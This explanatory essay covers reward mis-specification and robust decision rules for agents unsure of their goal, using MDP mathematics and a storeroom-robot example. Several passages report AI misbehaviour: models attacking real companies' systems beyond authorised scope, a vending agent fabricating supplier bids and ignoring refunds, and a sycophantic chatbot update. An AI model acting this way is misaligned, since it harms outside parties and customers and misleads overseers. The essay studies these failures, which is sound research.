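# Robust Decision Making When an Agent's Goal May Be Wrong

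## The intended goal, the stated goal and the agent's choice

Most theories of rational choice treat the goal as fixed and ask how an agent, meaning anything that picks among actions, should pursue it when the results of its actions are uncertain. A smaller body of work in decision theory, operations research and machine learning considers how the goal itself may be wrong, because the people who supplied it left something out, misjudged how much something mattered, or had a different situation in mind. This problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable, because a more capable agent is more likely to achieve the goal it was given, even where that goal is wrong.

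Suppose a shopkeeper asks a new assistant to clear the storeroom by closing time. The assistant could finish in an hour by throwing everything into the skip behind the shop, and the instruction doesn't rule this out. Hardly any assistant would do it, because they know that shops keep stock to sell it, and they can ask when in doubt. Economists describe a similar problem with contracts. A complete contract would settle what each party must do in every possible circumstance, but nobody can write one, so law and custom fill the gaps. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this point to AI systems. A complete contract with a machine would need the right reward for every input and every output, but real applications have too many possibilities to list, and human values are hard to turn into numbers. A robot given the shopkeeper's instruction may have none of the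 background knowledge that the assistant uses to interpret it.

The *intended goal* is what the shopkeeper wants, whether or not she has written it down. The *stated goal* is the one she gives the agent. Machine learning papers usually call the first the true reward and the second the proxy, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) does. The *candidate goals* are all the goals that might be the intended one, given what the agent knows. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) calls these the feasible reward set and names several things that can narrow it: limits that a user or expert sets beforehand, answers to questions, and observation of what the user does.

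A goal is *mis-specified* when pursuing it leads to behaviour that is worse, judged by the intended goal, than what the agent could have achieved. By this definition, a stated goal can differ from the intended one without being mis-specified. For example, the shopkeeper loses nothing if she cares a little more about speed than she said, but the robot would have worked the same way in either case.

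### Uncertainty about the goal and about the world

The robot may not know whether a box contains glass, or whether the shopkeeper minds if glass breaks. It can find out the first by opening the box, but it can learn the second only from what the shopkeeper says, does or objects to.

Regan and Boutilier argue for treating rewards separately because they are harder to learn than a system's dynamics. The dynamics (what tends to follow what) are often fairly stable within an application, and software can learn them from records. Rewards vary from user to user, and nobody can observe them directly except in special settings with simple, measurable criteria. Asking users is also difficult, because people struggle to put numbers on the strength of their preferences and a full specification needs a number for every state and action. People also easily confuse how good a state is in itself with how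 useful it is for reaching other good states. A theorist can still treat the shopkeeper's wishes mathematically as one more hidden fact about the world, but the evidence for them is different from the evidence for the dynamics.

It can be hard to tell which kind of mistake an agent has made. During 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that several of its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computers during security exercises. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the break-ins largely to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of a simulation. Anthropic revised that account in September, after its researchers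 re-ran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through the incident with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistaken belief is a poor explanation of its conduct.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company. The instructions didn't say whether the company was within the scope of the exercise, and the model assumed it was. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its error therefore looks much more like a mistake about what the people setting the task wanted.

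### Rewards, policies and visitation frequencies

The *Markov decision process* is the usual model for separating the goal from the world. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $\alpha(s)$ of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to record whatever still matters from the past, such as whether a vase has broken. The goal is represented by a *reward function* $r(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each state and action, so uncertainty about the goal is uncertainty about $r$ alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the process without its reward a world model.

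Other fields use different names for the same object. Control engineers minimise a cost, while machine learning researchers maximise a reward and utility theorists speak of the utility of a whole course of events (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*).

A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now is worth 0.81. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule giving the agent's action, or probabilities of actions, in each state. Its value under reward $r$ is the discounted total that it earns on average:

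$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

There is a second way to write this value, and much of the theory of uncertain goals depends on it. Count how often the policy takes each action in each state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards:

$$f^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

These are the policy's *visitation frequencies*; Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, call them its occupancy measure. The average reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all states and actions, of $r(s,a)$ times the probability of being in that state and taking that action. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, add up over all steps, collect the terms that share the same $r(s,a)$, and the value becomes

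$$V_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f^\pi(s,a)$$

For example, suppose the storeroom has two states, full and cleared, and the robot starts with a full room. Its policy is to work while the room is full. Each step of work clears the room with probability one half, and a cleared room stays cleared. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted visits to the full room come to $1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.5)$, about 1.82. All visits together come to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, which leaves 8.18 for the cleared room. If the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the room is cleared and 0 otherwise, the policy's value is 8.18. If the goal also subtracts 2 for every step of work, because work risks breakages, we can calculate the new value from the same visit totals, without simulating the robot again, as $8.18 - 2 \times 1.82$, about 4.55.

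Some authors multiply the frequencies by $1-\gamma$ so that they add up to one and can be read as shares, which are 18% and 82% here. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does this for a machine that starts in good condition and is replaced by its owner when worn. The good state's share is 0.690 with discounting and 0.667 without, because discounting gives more weight to the state where the process starts.

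Not every table of numbers is a possible set of frequencies. The visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the flow into it from all states:

$$\sum_a f(s',a) = \alpha(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s,a)$$

Any non-negative table that satisfies this equation comes from some policy. That policy's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $f(s,a)$ divided by the total for that state. Karwowski and colleagues describe the set of these tables as a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners all come from policies that never randomise. Finding the best policy for a known reward is therefore a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

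For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the policy's value, and averaging two goals' rewards averages the policy's values under those goals. The frequencies depend on the world and the policy but not on the goal, so an agent with fifty candidate goals can calculate a policy's frequencies once and use them to evaluate the policy under every goal. The value of the best policy is not linear in the reward, because changing the reward can change which policy is best.

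### Four ways a goal goes wrong

If a designer omits a consideration, it has a weight of zero in the linear formula, and the agent will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something the goal does count. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and forgot to exempt his food and family. A recent case comes from Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI system runs a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the second version has one headline score, the money in the system's account after a simulated year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a competitive run in which Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182, but invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

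Even a goal that mentions everything relevant can carry the wrong weights. Knox and colleagues checked reward functions from published research on self-driving cars by comparing a successful drive, a car that stays parked, and a drive that ends in a crash halfway. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven scored the crash above staying parked. The researchers then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward function favoured leaving it parked. The break-even chance of success $p$ solves

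$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the total reward of a drive. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.) A defender could reply that a heavy crash penalty teaches a learning system never to move. Knox and colleagues accept the risk, but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the final goal is still the right one.

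Wrong weights also occur in commercial systems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT whose training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

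Sometimes a stated goal works in the environments its author had in mind but fails in others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, whose robot must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and her reward function produces the behaviour she wants on both. Then the robot meets lava, which her reward function does not account for, and drives into it. The fault resembles an omission, but no trial on lawns and paths would have exposed it, because a reward function that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same driving there.

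Finally, training can instil a goal that nobody stated. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still got through the level skilfully but no longer went for the coin. The reward was already given only for getting the coin, so rewriting it would not have helped. In the training levels, heading for the end led to the same reward as heading for the coin.

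The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misgeneralisation and reserves goal misspecification for a faulty stated goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that one system can have both problems. Researchers are still working out how to predict what a trained agent will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

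These categories overlap, and other authors use different ones. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) separates goals that measure the right concept by the wrong quantity from goals that measure it over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. People may also ask for the wrong thing because they are mistaken about what the agent can do.

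### The storeroom as a table

Now suppose a robot takes the assistant's place and has three options. It can clear the room *Fast*, sweeping whole shelves into crates. It can clear it *Carefully*, wrapping things one by one, which takes longer and separates items that belonged together. Or it can *Leave* the room as it is. The shopkeeper said only "clear the storeroom", and the robot has three candidate goals: G1, empty the room; G2, empty it and keep things sorted; and G3, above all, break nothing.

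| Action | G1: empty the room | G2: empty it, keep things sorted | G3: above all, break nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 8 | −6 |
| Careful | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Leave | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row of the table is a policy, each column is a reward function, and each entry is the sum of rewards times visitation frequencies. Fast scores −6 under G3 because rushing breaks things. Careful scores slightly below Leave in that column because even careful handling carries some risk. Because the entries are linear in the rewards, the table also covers mixtures of the three goals. For example, if the shopkeeper's intended goal gave equal weight to G1 and G3, Fast would be worth 2, the average of 10 and −6.

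The robot is uncertain only about which column applies, since the entries already include what it knows about boxes, shelves and breakages. The table assumes that a point under G1 is worth as much as a point under G3, but the Markov decision process cannot determine how points under different goals compare. Multiplying every number in the G3 column by ten would leave the order of the actions under G3 unchanged, yet it could change which action is selected by a decision rule that compares numbers across columns.

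## Which errors in a goal change what the agent does

The harm an error in the goal does depends on how it changes the ranking of policies, and some very large errors don't change the ranking at all. In the storeroom table, G1 and G2 have quite different numbers, but both rank Fast first, Careful second and Leave last. If the shopkeeper stated one and meant the other, a robot choosing a single action would still choose the right one. G3 reverses the order, so confusing it with G1 or G2 leads the robot to the worst action available.

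### Errors that leave the ranking alone

The simplest harmless error is a change of scale. Value is linear in the reward, so multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank.

A less obvious case comes from training. An agent that earns nothing until the whole room is empty may take a long time to discover what it should do, so designers often add rewards for progress along the way. Engineers call this reward shaping. It can change the goal by accident, but one form of it never does. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

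$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over the first $T$ steps of a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ these additions total

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, under the same power of $\gamma$. If the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing as $T$ grows. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore moves the value of every policy by the same constant, and their order stays as it was.

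For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the full storeroom has potential 0, and the cleared one has potential 5. Clearing the room earns an extra $0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$. Each later step in the cleared room reduces the reward by 0.5, since $0.9 \times 5 - 5 = -0.5$. These deductions total 4.5 when discounted back to the moment of clearing, so the robot gains nothing overall.

If the designer gives the 4.5 reward but forgets the deductions, a robot that can put boxes back could empty and refill the room for as long as it runs, collecting 4.5 each time. The full formula prevents this because it deducts 5 for refilling the room, and discounting makes that deduction worth exactly the 4.5 gained one step before. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known faults in shaping to added rewards that do not come from a potential. The paper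 also contains a converse result. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than positive scaling and potential-based shaping may make a suboptimal policy look best.

Shaping does affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimate of each action's value.

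### Small errors in every state

Most mistakes in a goal change how it ranks policies, but if the mistake is small enough, the top-ranked policy is still nearly as good as the best one under the intended goal. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) bounds the loss for an agent that receives between 0 and 1 at each step, so that its discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the stated goal is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ at any step, whatever has happened so far, and the agent finds the best policy for the stated goal, then it loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ as judged by the intended goal.

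The proof is short. Write $V$ for value under the stated goal and $V^*$ for value under the intended one. Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for the stated goal and $\pi^*$ the best for the intended goal. For any single policy, the two values differ by at most $\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Call this amount $\delta$. Then

$$V^*(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; V(\hat\pi) - \delta \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - \delta \;\ge\; V^*(\pi^*) - 2\delta$$

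The first and last steps each replace one goal with the other, with a loss of $\delta$ each time. The middle step holds because no policy scores higher than $\hat\pi$ under the stated goal.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta$ is 1 and the agent loses at most 2, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. It can lose the full 2. Suppose one action is worth 1 at every step and another 0.98, but both are worth 0.99 under the stated goal. The agent is indifferent and may always take the worse action, losing 0.02 a step, which adds up to 2 with discounting. Independent random errors may not cancel out either. Tětek and colleagues describe an environment where the agent loses $\epsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ on average from such errors of size $\epsilon$, or 0.5 here.

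The bound assumes a perfect maximiser. An agent that plans imperfectly also loses value through its planning errors, and this loss can grow if the agent can rewrite its own decision rule. In the worst case, with $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial loss of 0.1 from planning errors could grow to the maximum of 100 in about 690 steps. A slightly wrong utility does not cause this growth by itself, because a perfect maximiser never rewrites itself in a way that scores lower under its stated goal.

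The effect of an error also depends on its size relative to the average reward the agent can get. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at a stepping stone or go on to a goal with a large reward $M$, after which it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The stated goal is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it wrongly gives a reward of $M/20$. The agent maximizes the stated reward by staying at the stepping stone forever, so it never reaches the real goal. If rewards are scaled so that $M$ is 1, then $\epsilon$ is 0.05, and the same argument applied to average rewards allows a loss of 0.1 per step. But even the best policy visits the real goal so rarely that it averages less than 0.05 per step, so the agent can lose all of that reward and stay within the bound.

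### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a stated goal that omits things the user cares about. They describe the world by a list of $L$ numerical attributes and assume the following:

- The user's utility $U$ rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state $s$ is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot go.
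- The stated goal mentions fewer than $L$ attributes and rises with each one it mentions.
- The robot changes the world gradually, through feasible states only, until the stated goal is as high as it can get. The user knows nothing else about its route.

All three functions are continuous. If the state of the world converges under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one.

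Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The resource limit is that their squares add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being start high, but the stated goal counts only revenue and engagement. For illustration, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a utility of 16. If the robot shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. If no attribute can go below zero, utility then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall, and find that the designers eventually lose utility whichever two attributes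 they include in the goal.

A fall from 16 to 14 is not ruinous, but the main theorem gives a condition under which the loss is unlimited. For every $u$, the set of states that the cost function allows and that have utility of at least $u$, ignoring the floors, must be compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than $u$. The condition holds, given some technical requirements, if the user gains less and less from each attribute, relative to its cost, as that attribute increases. When the condition holds, the robot drives utility down to any level $u$, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true for every stated goal that leaves something out and for any optimisation method the robot uses, but it is not guaranteed without compactness.

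A smaller example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows the floor's effect more clearly. Utility is the sum of two attributes, $x$ and $y$, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The stated goal includes only $x$. With floors at zero, the robot ends with $y$ at 0 and $x$ at about 4.25. If both attributes began at 3, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If both began at 2, utility rises slightly. If the floor of $y$ is lowered to −10, the robot gives up ten more units of $y$ to raise $x$ from 4.25 to 4.32, and utility drops to about −5.7. With a floor of −100, utility drops to about −96, with almost no further gain in $x$.

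Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It doesn't guarantee harm, since a robot that starts with both attributes at 2 improves the situation. It also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although bounded utility functions can lead to the same failure. For instance, using an S-shaped curve to squeeze $x + y$ into the range from 0 to 1 preserves the ranking of states and the robot's bad choice. Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, the robot must eventually make things worse than they were at the start. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states and is more plausible for a real shop or school, but it doesn't determine how soon the harm occurs.

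### Why one theorem promises little loss and the other ruin

One result gives a loss of 2% and the other a loss without limit because only Tětek and colleagues require the stated goal to be nearly right in every state the agent could bring about. A goal that omits $y$ is wrong by an amount that depends on $y$, and the robot itself pushes $y$ towards its extreme.

We can apply the small-error argument to the two-attribute case. Only the final state counts there, so the robot can lose at most $2\epsilon$. With floors at zero, $y$ ranges from 0 to 4.25. Adding 2.125 to the stated goal changes none of the robot's choices and reduces the goal's largest error to 2.125, so the bound is 4.25. The best feasible state has both attributes at 3.32 and a utility of 6.64, and the robot loses 2.4 relative to it. With the floor of $y$ at −100, the same calculation gives a bound of about 104, and the robot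 loses about 102. The bound still holds, but it is too large to be reassuring. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell allow the floor to be arbitrarily low, so no fixed $\epsilon$ covers all their cases.

The error that matters to a designer is the goal's error in the worst state the agent could reach. Trials in ordinary states do not measure this error, as with Alice's robot and the lava.

### Remedies for an incomplete goal

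Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that holds fixed every attribute the stated goal omits. If the goal correctly values the attributes it includes when the others stay fixed, any gain on that goal is a real gain. Holding the omitted attributes fixed is difficult because the robot must protect many things that nobody has listed.

They also let the user revise the goal, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone doesn't guarantee that the user benefits, because a wasteful robot could wreck an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in a mentioned one before the first review. A user who fears the worst case should then switch the robot off at once. They therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the mentioned ones. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility it adds per unit of resource. If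 the stated goal always contains the most sensitive attributes, and the robot works slowly enough between reviews, utility keeps rising until an omitted attribute becomes as sensitive as the mentioned ones.

The recommendation service follows this pattern. At the start, a unit of resource raises utility seven times as much when put into revenue as when put into diversity, so it is sensible to mention only revenue and engagement. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its peak, so the designers should stop.

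When the two ideas are combined, the robot trades only between the most and the least sensitive attributes and freezes the rest, while the user keeps updating which ones those are. This process reaches the best feasible state, though the proof also requires compactness, a concave utility and a convex cost. Neth objects that the user would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity in every state, and a user who could do that would have little need for an incomplete goal. Neth instead suggests running the robot until things start getting worse, then stopping it and looking for a better goal. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving and the ability to switch the robot off, but the robot may never reach the best state.

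### Wrong models that still pick the best action

The size of an error is also an unreliable guide when the error is large, because an agent can badly misjudge rewards and still act well. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) studies bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions and observes its reward. The agent fits a simple model to what it has seen, and the true rewards may not match any version of that model.

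Suppose two actions give rewards of 20 and 3. The agent assumes that the rewards are $3\theta$ and $\theta$ for some number $\theta$, which it estimates by least squares. Data from the first action alone would give an estimate of about 6.7, and data from the second alone would give 3. The estimate is always a weighted average of these two numbers, with weights that depend on how often the agent has tried each action. Every such average is positive, so the agent always correctly rates the first action higher.

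If the actions give rewards of 20 and 18 instead, even the closest version of the model is wrong by 8.5, more than four times the gap between the actions, yet the agent still picks the better one. If the rewards are swapped to 18 and 20, the closest version is wrong by 10.5, which is only slightly more. But $\theta$ is still positive, so the model still assigns the first action a higher reward, and the agent loses 2 in every round that it follows the model.

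Banerjee and Gopalan define the *robust region* as the set of true rewards for which every possible estimate picks the best action. For a linear model with $d$ parameters, they give an exact test of whether a reward is in this region. For every set of $d$ actions with linearly independent features, they solve for the parameters that fit those actions' rewards perfectly and check whether these parameters rank the best action first. If they always do, every least-squares estimate also ranks it first, because each estimate is a weighted average of these solutions.

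A standard algorithm takes the action that looks best, except that in round $t$ it explores at random with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$. Inside the robust region, its total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. In earlier worst-case results, the total grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Banerjee and Gopalan extend the idea to Markov decision processes with a fixed number of steps. There, if the right action has the highest fitted value in every state at the next step, the same must be true at the current step.

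These agents have an advantage over an agent with a mis-specified goal because they observe the real rewards and only their model of them is wrong. If the shopkeeper's robot has a reward function with no penalty for broken glass, it will never observe one, however much experience it gets.

### Choosing which candidate goals to keep

An agent that is unsure of its goal gains nothing from considering two candidate goals that always rank policies the same way. G1 and G2 come close to this, but their rankings differ if the robot may toss a coin to choose between Fast and Leave. The toss is worth 5.5 under G1, less than Careful's 6, but 4.5 under G2, more than Careful's 3.

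Exact duplicates are common when an algorithm generates the candidates. Reward-robust reinforcement learning usually admits every reward within some distance of a base reward, then looks for the maximin policy, the one whose value under its least favourable candidate is highest. In practice, one part of the algorithm improves the policy while another, the adversary, searches for the reward that gives the policy the lowest value. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* that distance between rewards is a poor measure here, because shaping can change a reward greatly without changing the ranking of policies.

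One example has two actions that both lead from one state to the same next state. Their rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the candidate reward pairs fill a square. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, so only the difference $r_1 - r_2$ affects the choice. Candidates with the same difference lie on the same diagonal and are duplicates, so keeping one from each diagonal reduces the square to a line. An adversary searching the whole square with noisy estimates can waste effort moving along a diagonal, which doesn't change the policy.

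Liu and colleagues prove that replacing each group of duplicate rewards with one representative does not change any policy's worst-case value, so the maximin policy also stays the same. Each reward gives a policy the same value as its representative does, so the policy's lowest value over the representatives equals its lowest over the full set.

This depends on Liu and colleagues' convention of giving the starting state a potential of zero. Shaping shifts all values under a reward by a constant, and the convention makes that constant zero. Without it, the constant may differ between rewards in the set, which can change a worst case even though it changes no ranking. In the storeroom table, the worst scores of Fast, Careful and Leave are −6, 0 and 1, so maximin picks Leave. Subtracting 10 from every entry under G1 changes no action's rank under any goal, but the worst scores become −6, −4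 and −9, and maximin now picks Careful. In the two-action example, the convention means that whatever merging subtracts from the two rewards must be added back through later rewards in the second state. Anyone merging candidate goals by hand needs to take the same care.

In a small grid world, the standard method's adversary kept spending a significant share of its updates on duplicates, and merging them substantially raised the worst-case value. Liu and colleagues also compared training with and without merging on eight larger tasks, including simulated walking robots, two Atari games and a robotic hand. Both versions used an entropy or a KL penalty, which protect against certain sets of wrong rewards. Merging raised the average score on every task, by 9% to 38% with the entropy penalty and by 12% to 108% with the KL penalty. The largest gain was on HalfCheetah, a running robot, where the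 score rose from 1,583 to 3,288. These scores use the original reward, so they mostly show that the agents learned better.

A more direct test of robustness added random shifts to the reward during training, so that walking backwards could be rewarded, and then scored the policies by the original reward. On the Walker2d robot, with the entropy penalty, the standard method scored −260 and the merged version −188, both poor results. When Liu and colleagues restored the shaping component they had removed, a quarter at a time, the score fell from −188 to −197, −207, −252 and finally −260. All five rewards rank policies identically, so a perfect optimiser would have done equally well with each. The merged version's higher score must therefore come from easier learning, which fits Wiewiora's finding that shaping acts like a change to the learner's first guess.

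The method merges only duplicates that come from shaping. Liu and colleagues list other kinds that it misses, such as rewards that differ by a positive multiple or only on transitions the agent can never reach. Merging also cannot add a missing goal. If the robot's candidates all lie close to "empty the room", G3 is not among them before or after merging, and Fast remains the best action under every goal the robot considers.

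## Rules for choosing when several goals are possible

If one action is best under every candidate goal, the agent can take it without knowing which goal is intended. When different goals favor different actions, the agent needs a rule for weighing the goals against each other. Three well-known rules lead to three different actions in the storeroom, and each depends on an assumption about how to compare points under different goals.

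### What all the candidate goals agree on

One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good under every candidate goal and better under at least one. An agent loses nothing by discarding dominated actions, but the storeroom example has none, because G3 ranks the three actions in the opposite order to G1 and G2. Choosing randomly between Fast and Leave does not dominate Careful either, whatever the probabilities. To match Careful's 6 under G1, the robot would have to pick Fast with probability at least 5/9, but to match Careful's 0 under G3, it could pick Fast with probability at most 1/7.

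Careful is the best action under some mixtures of the candidate goals, though not under any single candidate. If the intended goal gave equal weight to G1 and G3, Careful would be worth 3, Fast 2 and Leave 1. The robot therefore shouldn't discard an action just because it isn't the best under any single candidate.

Economists have studied this kind of unanimity as part of the theory of incomplete preferences. The standard theory of expected utility assumes completeness, which means that a person can compare any two options. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without that assumption. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, then showed how to represent incomplete preferences exactly. They consider a person who compares lotteries, meaning probability distributions over prizes, and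 whose preferences are transitive. Write $p \succeq q$ when the person finds $p$ at least as good as $q$. They assume two more conditions:

- Independence: if $p \succeq q$, this remains true after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- Continuity: if $p_n \succeq q_n$ for every $n$, and the two sequences converge to $p$ and $q$, then $p \succeq q$.

When the set of prizes is compact, as every finite set is, the preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a set $U$ of continuous utility functions such that

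$$p \succeq q \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

If the person can compare every pair of lotteries, a single function is enough. Otherwise, some pairs contain a lottery that is better than the other under one function and worse under another, and the person has no preference between the two.

Dubra and colleagues also show that two sets of functions express the same preferences exactly when they generate the same collection. A set generates its collection by multiplying its functions by non-negative numbers, adding them together, adding constants, and including the limits of the results. In the storeroom, multiplying G3 by ten, adding 5 to it, or listing the average of G1 and G3 as a fourth candidate therefore doesn't change which actions dominate which, and dominance doesn't require comparing points across goals.

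A similar result applies to policies. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a weaker continuity condition is enough for such a result on any convex set of countable dimension. The visitation frequencies of a finite Markov decision process form such a set, and choosing between two policies by a coin toss at the start averages their frequencies. Any incomplete ranking of policies that satisfies the conditions therefore corresponds to a set of reward functions.

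The same mathematics applies to two different situations. Dubra and colleagues consider a person who cannot decide, or a group whose members want different things. The shopkeeper, by contrast, may know what she wants even though the robot does not. In her case one of the candidate goals is right, and the robot could learn which one by asking her.

Unanimity also limits the other rules, because none of them should choose a dominated action. Averaging meets this requirement if it gives every candidate some weight. Dubra and colleagues prove that a suitable weighted sum of the functions in $U$ never contradicts a preference shared by all of them, so its best option is always undominated. However, the incomplete preferences can't be recovered from the sum alone. Many weightings avoid dominated actions, and unanimity gives no reason to choose one over another.

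### Three rules and three actions

*Averaging* weights each goal by its probability and picks the action with the highest average value. *Maximin* looks only at each action's lowest value, and *minimax regret* looks at the most that each action could lose against the best action for the same goal. Here are the results for the storeroom, with a probability of one third for each goal:

| Action | Average value | Lowest value | Regret under G1, G2, G3 | Largest regret |
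|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | −6 | 0, 0, 7 | 7 |
| Careful | 3 | 0 | 4, 5, 1 | 5 |
| Leave | 1 | 1 | 9, 7, 0 | 9 |

Averaging picks Fast, maximin picks Leave, and minimax regret picks Careful.

For policies, Regan and Boutilier write the largest regret in terms of visitation frequencies. If $f$ holds the frequencies of the chosen policy, $g$ those of any other policy, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards, it is

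$$MR(f) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ \max_{g} \ (r \cdot g - r \cdot f)$$

Choosing a policy by minimax regret is like playing a game against an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the candidate reward that gives it the largest regret. If the minimax regret policy's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy would have done better by more than $\delta$, whichever candidate is right. For example, the policy Careful has a largest regret of 5, so it can never score more than 5 points below the best choice.

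Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative. It counts a low value against a policy even when no other policy could have done better under that reward. In the storeroom, no action scores above 1 under G3, so G3 alone determines which action maximin chooses. The robot leaves the room full to gain 1 point over Careful under G3, although it loses 5 points under G1 and 2 under G2.

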